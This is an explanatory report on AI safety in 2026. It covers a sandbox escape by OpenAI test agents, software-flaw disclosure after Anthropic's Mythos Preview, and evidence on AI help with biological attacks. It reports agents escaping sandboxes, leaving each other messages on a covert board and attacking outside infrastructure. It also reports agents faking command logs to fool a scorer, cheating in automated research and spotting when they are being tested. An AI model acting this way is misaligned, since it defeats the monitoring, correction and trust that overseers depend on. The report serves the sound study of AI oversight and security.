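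Investigators also need accurate records of what an agent did. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, agents had inserted false entries about the commands they had run. The entries that METR saw were small experiments, easy to notice, and meant to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, the investigators found the false entries only on their second-to-last day. They also had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

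Testing before release has become less reliable too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that a Claude 4.6 model remarked so frequently on being tested that the results could not be reliable evidence of its alignment.

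Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can fail in ways nobody has written a test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some staff a model designed to work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. That was a sensible response, but OpenAI wrote the new tests only after staff had found the failures by using the model.

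METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents much more deeply. According to The Decoder, these researchers would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its own investigators had six days at OpenAI.

### Containing failures

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 4 July, the agents used a shared internal service so heavily that it crashed. The leaders of the response did not know what the agents had been using the service for. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then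 resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

Better sandboxes would have helped, and the agents did use previously unknown flaws. But this was also an ordinary failure of communication inside a company, which alignment research can't fix.

On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Testers often remove safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability, so a test can itself be dangerous if the sandbox fails.

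OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the company's response to the July attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes new monitoring under which OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

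In July, the first 50 or so agents took a few hours to find the main board, so a response within about an hour would probably have made a difference. It would be less useful against agents that could do serious damage in minutes. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's new internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. The act was minor, but OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. By November it had concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, and that no company should rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models. It also has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out of its sandboxes. These safeguards are much stronger than those it had in July, but for now the main evidence that they work is OpenAI's own testing.

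### Can AI do the safety research?

If models improve faster than people can study them, developers could try to use AI to speed up safety research. Anthropic has tested this more than once. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), its agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in an alignment experiment in April 2026 and did much better than human researchers, though the agents also found ways to cheat.

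A broader experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten common failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document).

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

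$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

A model that rose from 40% to 85% on an honesty test would close 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

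An AI monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the benchmarks' own data. The scoring program disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

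Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison was uneven, as the table shows.

| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tried | About 150 per failure | 30 ideas in total |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours per idea |
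| Feedback | A score after each attempt | None |
| Cost per hour | About $4 for each agent's use of the AI model | $150 for each researcher |
| Gap closed on deception | 85% on average across several runs | 20% on average across six researchers |

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. And the human average may hide some good ideas, since Anthropic says that its best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, but see it as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine. More surprisingly, the 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

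The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The monitor that checked for cheating was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which could read the agents' reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that tried harder to hide its cheating might evade the monitor.

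They also tried the approach on a much larger model. In about 60 hours, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a way to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that closed 65% of the gap, close to the released version's 72%. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. But in this experiment the agents had been improving the model against Petri, the same audit that produced the score, so the result is weaker evidence than success on a hidden test.

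The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Automated researchers need a benchmark to work towards, and OpenAI built its test for attacks on infrastructure only after its agents had carried out such attacks. Each method in the study also took half an hour to try. A failure that appears only after agents have worked together for days would take far longer to study, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

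They also did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because OpenAI found that cheating increased during reinforcement learning. Automated research already looks useful for failures that people know how to measure, but no one has yet shown that it works on the kind that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Safety cases

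Another approach is to make developers argue that a system is safe before they proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents, and ideally full safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Assessing safety during training rather than just before deployment makes sense after July, when the harm came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

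*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training models. A team that wants to train a model has to explain how it will prevent bad behaviour, how the sandbox will contain the model and how monitors will catch problems. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company has to publish its findings.

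This might have stopped the July tests if OpenAI had applied it to them. A dissenter who knew what the internal team had seen in May could have asked why supposedly isolated agents were leaving messages for each other, but one who didn't know might have approved the case because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it worked. Reviewers can only judge a safety case on the evidence they have, and those with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model.

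OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. By November it said it had begun using them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the company has since proposed that all developers pass shared checks, starting with monitorability, but left open what would count as a pass.

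### What company frameworks commit to

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that explains how they will manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a company will add if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones. In all three, the company set conditions for halting development if its safeguards were not good enough and said it intended to explore outside oversight.

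In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not stop unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. OpenAI has made a similar argument for shared rules. thezvi observed that Anthropic was in a strong position after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a pledge that depends on competitors is weakest when several companies are racing closely, which is also when they are most likely to rush.

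OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a company will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts its own interests, but both pauses came after agents had already escaped.

Most of these commitments are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun writing some into law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

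### How far behind is the field?

In May 2026, over 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore and set priorities for safety research. They agreed that today's science does not adequately cover some severe risks, and that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work. Like Bengio and colleagues, they worried about models that behave differently when tested. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if companies had had stronger incentives to use them.

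OpenAI's experience in July supports both complaints. Nobody knew how to train a model to reliably refuse to join the attack, which is a research problem. But OpenAI also had monitors that could probably have caught the attack, and it had not switched them on. On this evidence, technical safety research is not ready for the most capable agents of 2026 when they work for long periods with few safeguards. It is more ready for ordinary chatbot use, where several layers of protection surround the model and many common failures have benchmarks.

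The participants in Singapore estimated that AI investment in 2026 would exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy. Money for independent safety research comes in much smaller amounts. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds alignment research outside the company. METR's three investigators used about $400,000 of AI model time, which OpenAI provided free, for a brief investigation of a single incident. At that price, $7.5 million would cover the model time for about 19 such investigations, but not the investigators' pay.

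## What happened when AI became good at finding software flaws?

The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 relied partly on previously unknown software flaws. Three months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding such flaws that the company refused to release it publicly. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders' progress is probably the best evidence so far of how society adapts to a sudden advance in AI, because the capability was real, they had a head start, and there are public counts of the flaws they fixed.

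### How people normally fix a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do things its owner didn't mean to allow, such as reading other people's messages or taking over a server. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw in an attack, and a patch is a change to the code that fixes the flaw.

Someone who finds a vulnerability has to tell the people who can fix it without helping those who would abuse it. The industry usually does this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and waits for a patch. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), the finder normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the developer finishes one sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, since they remain exposed until they do. Most published vulnerabilities get a number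 in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so security staff call them CVEs.

This arrangement works if developers can handle reports as fast as they arrive, and if attackers rarely discover the same flaw before it is fixed. AI has made both conditions harder to meet.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

AI models had been getting better at finding software flaws for over a year. TuttoTech's *Anthropic lancia OSS Scanner, scansioni di sicurezza gratuite con l'IA* (2026) reports that the best scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model needed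 little or no prompting. Anthropic released it to the public.

Mythos Preview was somewhat better than existing models at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a research note from an industry body, reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a test of writing exploits, it succeeded 72.4% of the time, while existing models almost never did. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash computers running the operating system OpenBSD, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that five million automated tests had missed. It also worked out how to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. With a forged certificate, a criminal could run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

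According to Anthropic, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so the result is good evidence about poorly protected companies but much weaker evidence about well-protected ones.

Anthropic concluded that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. At first it said it would never make Mythos Preview generally available and would develop a new Opus model with safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, according to *Svenska projektet får använda förbjudna LLM:en*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. By May, Anthropic was hoping to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

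Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations soon had access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

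Withholding the model was meant to limit the spread of its capabilities and give these defenders more time to adapt than everyone else. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months.

Within about a month, the partners had together identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

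### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, then tried to reproduce 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. If the same share of the unchecked ones were high or critical, the model had found nearly 3,900 such flaws.

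Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each open-source project, and they had patched 75. It knew of another 827 confirmed ones that it had not yet reported. Some of the 530 are not among the 1,094, because some maintainers asked for reports that no person had checked, and for those Anthropic relied on the model's own rating.

Other accounts of the same day's figures give 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched, counting all four levels of severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies these totals from the web page where Anthropic tracks its progress. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 1,066 medium or low ones, of which maintainers had patched 22, or 2%, compared with 14% of the serious ones. Most of the milder flaws came from 1,129 unchecked reports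 that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers at their request. Maintainers were slow overall, but they seem to have started with the worst problems.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90-day windows had just begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

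Later figures show that the first reason, waiting for the deadline, can't explain most of the shortfall. By 2 November, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by May. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches by then. Even if all of them were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of the batch. The true share could be a little higher, since Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals and may still be missing unannounced patches.

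The table shows both sets of May figures and the November figures. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models. The May figures for checks at all severities come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*.

| | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
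| Judged to be real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a patch also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### Why finding flaws faster makes the queue longer

A simple queue shows how both of those things can happen. Suppose a project receives $a$ reports a week and can repair $r$ of them. If $a$ is larger than $r$, a backlog that starts at $B_0$ will after $t$ weeks have grown to

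$$B(t) = B_0 + (a - r)\,t,$$

and a new report that joins the back of the queue will wait $B(t)/r$ weeks.

A small team that can fix five flaws a week has no backlog if it receives four reports a week. If AI tools raise that to 40, the backlog grows by 35 a week. After two weeks, 70 reports are waiting and a new one will take 14 weeks to reach the front, longer than the 90 days that coordinated disclosure allows. After ten weeks, the wait is 70 weeks.

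According to Anthropic's figures, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week between 22 May and 2 November, while the number of patches rose by about 23 a week.

The imaginary team could protect its users fairly well by fixing the worst flaws first. If one report in ten is serious, that makes four a week, which the team can manage. However, it has to evaluate all 40 reports to find those four. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source projects, says that each report can take hours or days to evaluate. Even at two hours each, the reports would take 80 hours a week, which is the full working time of two people and leaves them no time to fix flaws.

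Suspected flaws also wait for human review before they reach maintainers. By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 suspected flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. That month it launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up. In a trial, testers checked 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was wrong. Anthropic recommends the service only for teams that can already keep up with serious reports, which is sensible because skipping the review just moves the backlog to maintainers.

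Maintainers may find that few of the vulnerabilities reported to them are real, as happened with curl, a data-transfer program with some 20 billion installations. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer describes an email that arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. His team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

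Stenberg still thought the reports were high quality, since 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem. But they were far too long, and the team usually had to write the fixes itself. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open. If the findings stay this trivial, he may reconsider taking part.

curl is an unusually well-tested program, so other projects may have worse flaws waiting. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes one of the internet's main encryption libraries, told Anthropic that its reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them especially useful when they included a working exploit, because an engineer could then confirm the flaw at once.

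### Volunteers and companies

Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws much faster. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. In three weeks, customers used it with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these were, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figure. It offers a plausible explanation for the speed, which is that a company can tell its staff to fix its code, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who first has to receive and understand a stranger's report.

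Open-source projects can fix flaws quickly if they have paid engineers, as Mozilla did with its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, 180 of them severe. Mozilla fixed those before release, and in April it fixed 423 vulnerabilities in all, compared with a record of 31 the year before, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*.

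Microsoft's numbers are larger still, with more than 5,100 security fixes shipped in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's weekly column *This Week In Security* (2026). In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. In terms of the queue, these organisations raised $r$ along with $a$.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software were struggling even before Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described in March how AI agents were flooding popular projects with poor reports. curl had stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities because of them, and smaller projects feared they would be next.

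The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants that month, funded by seven technology companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, to help maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls this a genuine start. With Glasswing, Anthropic committed another $4 million to open-source foundations and $100 million in credits for partners to use the model. Partners can spend the credits on writing patches as well as finding flaws, but the programme still committed 25 times as much to the use of AI as to the foundations that support overworked maintainers.

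A patch also does nothing until somebody installs it, and installing it quickly can be risky. After Microsoft's April update, some important Windows servers restarted repeatedly until the company issued an emergency fix, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Failures like this give administrators a reason to test updates before installing them. With over a thousand fixes arriving in some months, every company that uses the software has a third queue, made up of patches waiting to be tested and installed.

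### Can anyone check the numbers?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized Anthropic's May report. He welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

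He gave no evidence for this last claim, but Stenberg's experience partly supports it. When someone ran Mythos Preview on curl's code in May, it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted one, of low severity. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) reports Stenberg's view that there was no evidence Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, which had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. He added that results might differ for other software. Schneier and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to, since Schneier was talking about finding flaws and most of Mythos Preview's measured advantage was in writing exploits.

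Anthropic has good reason to withhold details, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It has also partly answered the complaint with a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the description hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it said it did, but not that the finding was serious.

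The ledger has raised questions about Claude's severity ratings and the number of flaws fixed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. Some of the gap may exist because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's questions about Garrity's analysis.

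The high rate of real findings, now 94.2%, is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The same page says that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many had turned out to be repeats of Anthropic's other findings. Some maintainers have presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

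Duplicates and inflated ratings, if anything, make the backlog worse, because maintainers have to read those reports too. But they also mean that the 4,458 reports without a patch should not count as 4,458 separate, serious vulnerabilities.

### How banks and governments responded

Banks were among the first organisations to use the model, and JPMorganChase joined Glasswing at its launch. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to the bank. This shows that such a model can defend against fraud as well as find flaws, but it is a single case that Anthropic chose to publicise.

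Much of the US government's response was an effort to cope with the number of reported flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a database that adds details such as severity to CVEs, and many companies' security tools depend on it. NIST added these details to 42,000 entries in 2025 but could not keep up in 2026. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are already using and flaws in software that is critical or that the federal government runs. This is reasonable, but companies may have to judge the danger of other flaws themselves.

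CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must patch these by a deadline. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, CISA added it to the list on 9 November and gave agencies three days to patch it. CISA decided quickly by the standards of most institutions, but the attacks had already begun, and its decision binds only federal agencies.

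The government also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice from Anthropic. Suspending access could delay misuse, but it would also stop defenders from using the models.

### When others could find the same flaws

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a very large jump in capability in the same month as Anthropic's model. By July, an open-weight model had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks once.

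Most of the 2026 surge in reported vulnerabilities did not come from Glasswing's open-source scans. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. That count may miss flaws that partners such as Microsoft found with Anthropic's model and announced under their own names. Even so, many people were clearly finding vulnerabilities with other tools.

This weakens the second condition for coordinated disclosure, that attackers rarely find the same flaw during the wait. OpenSSH's developers have several times seen an AI tool find a security bug and a different researcher then find it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Some projects receive AI-assisted reports of the same flaw from several people within hours of a new release, according to Elektroniktidningen. If honest researchers can find a flaw that quickly,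 criminals might too, and keeping it secret for 90 days would then mainly help the criminals.

Software flaws have also become harder to keep secret. In November, the research firm Calif had to announce a serious flaw in Java early because word of it had leaked. The same thing had happened to Calif a month earlier with PHP, another programming language. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes for Java that afternoon, but Hackaday points out that users have to replace Java everywhere they run it, including in every application that comes with its own copy.

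Some developers have changed how they work. curl now handles minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Oracle now releases its main security updates every month instead of every three months. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them. This could greatly shorten the queue, but customers risk installing a faulty patch.

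### Did real attacks increase?

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers use has not risen with the number that people find. In the first half of 2026, it was no higher than a year earlier, Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). By mid-November, only about 200 of the year's roughly 95,000 CVEs were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Hackaday reported in October that attackers had used 26 of the more than 4,000 flaws that Microsoft had fixed.

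VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It is hard to tell whether it did, because attackers would also use few of the flaws if defenders found and fixed them first, and because most of the flaws Mythos Preview found are still secret.

These counts also show only how many different flaws attackers use, not how many organisations they break into, and a single flaw can let them into thousands. The counts lag behind the attacks too. A group of suspected Chinese spies began using a flaw in VMware's vCenter software by early September, more than two months before there was a patch, but Google revealed this only in November.

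There is better evidence that attacks are getting faster. The Cloud Security Alliance says that the typical time between the announcement of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours. Its figures are second-hand, and most of the drop came before Mythos Preview. It also says that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within a day of disclosure. This is probably a share of the few CVEs that attackers exploit at all. It can't be a share of all CVEs, because that would mean tens of thousands of exploited flaws a year.

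AI is now part of some attacks. In early 2026, before Mythos Preview, one attacker used AI tools to scan 2,516 Fortinet security devices in 106 countries and got into more than 600. In November, Google and its security firm Mandiant reported that attackers had begun letting AI agents carry out whole stages of a break-in. At least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

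Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old code with the new, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. When this took a skilled person days or weeks, a company had time to test an update before installing it. If an AI agent can do this in hours, every patch protects the people who install it immediately but increases the danger for those who wait, including hospitals and power companies that can't simply restart their machines.

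## Could health systems cope with an AI-aided biological attack?

Defences against an engineered virus would be much slower than those that dealt with Mythos Preview's discoveries. A software company can sometimes write a patch in hours and send it to every customer the same day, but doctors have nothing like that for a new disease. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help. How urgently health systems need to prepare for one depends partly on how much AI would help an attacker, and the evidence on that is mixed.

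### Does AI help beginners in a real laboratory?

AI models outperform experts on several written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether a beginner could do the lab work. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

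Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a dangerous virus, but used a harmless one. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

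The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far worse than expected.

| Share completing the central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
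| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them, but it probably didn't triple them. This estimate is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis, because the researchers chose the method after the main result came in. Still, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

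The trial doesn't settle the matter for 2026 models. Participants got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and companies have released much stronger models since. A better chatbot might not help much if participants failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, which may be why both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. But the testing organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the same trial could well come out differently today, but nobody appears to have published a repeat.

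In other ways, the trial may have made an attack look too easy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to notice bad advice and use good advice.

### What the latest system cards claim

Companies publish a system card with each major model to report their safety tests. In OpenAI's cards, "High" biological capability means roughly that a model could help people with basic training create known threats, and "Critical" means it could help experts create highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in a November 2026 system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

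Outside testing produced broadly similar results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump. But it also found that an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused one category of dangerous request. OpenAI corrected this before release, and every version with full safeguards refused those requests throughout testing.

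Anthropic has two similar thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In June 2026, it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In a summary reproduced as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

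Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In extracts quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that specialists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their test projects without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no project scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. thezvi agrees that the model is probably below the CB-2 threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put it above. This is a fair complaint, because health officials get little warning from a threshold that nobody can check.

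Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

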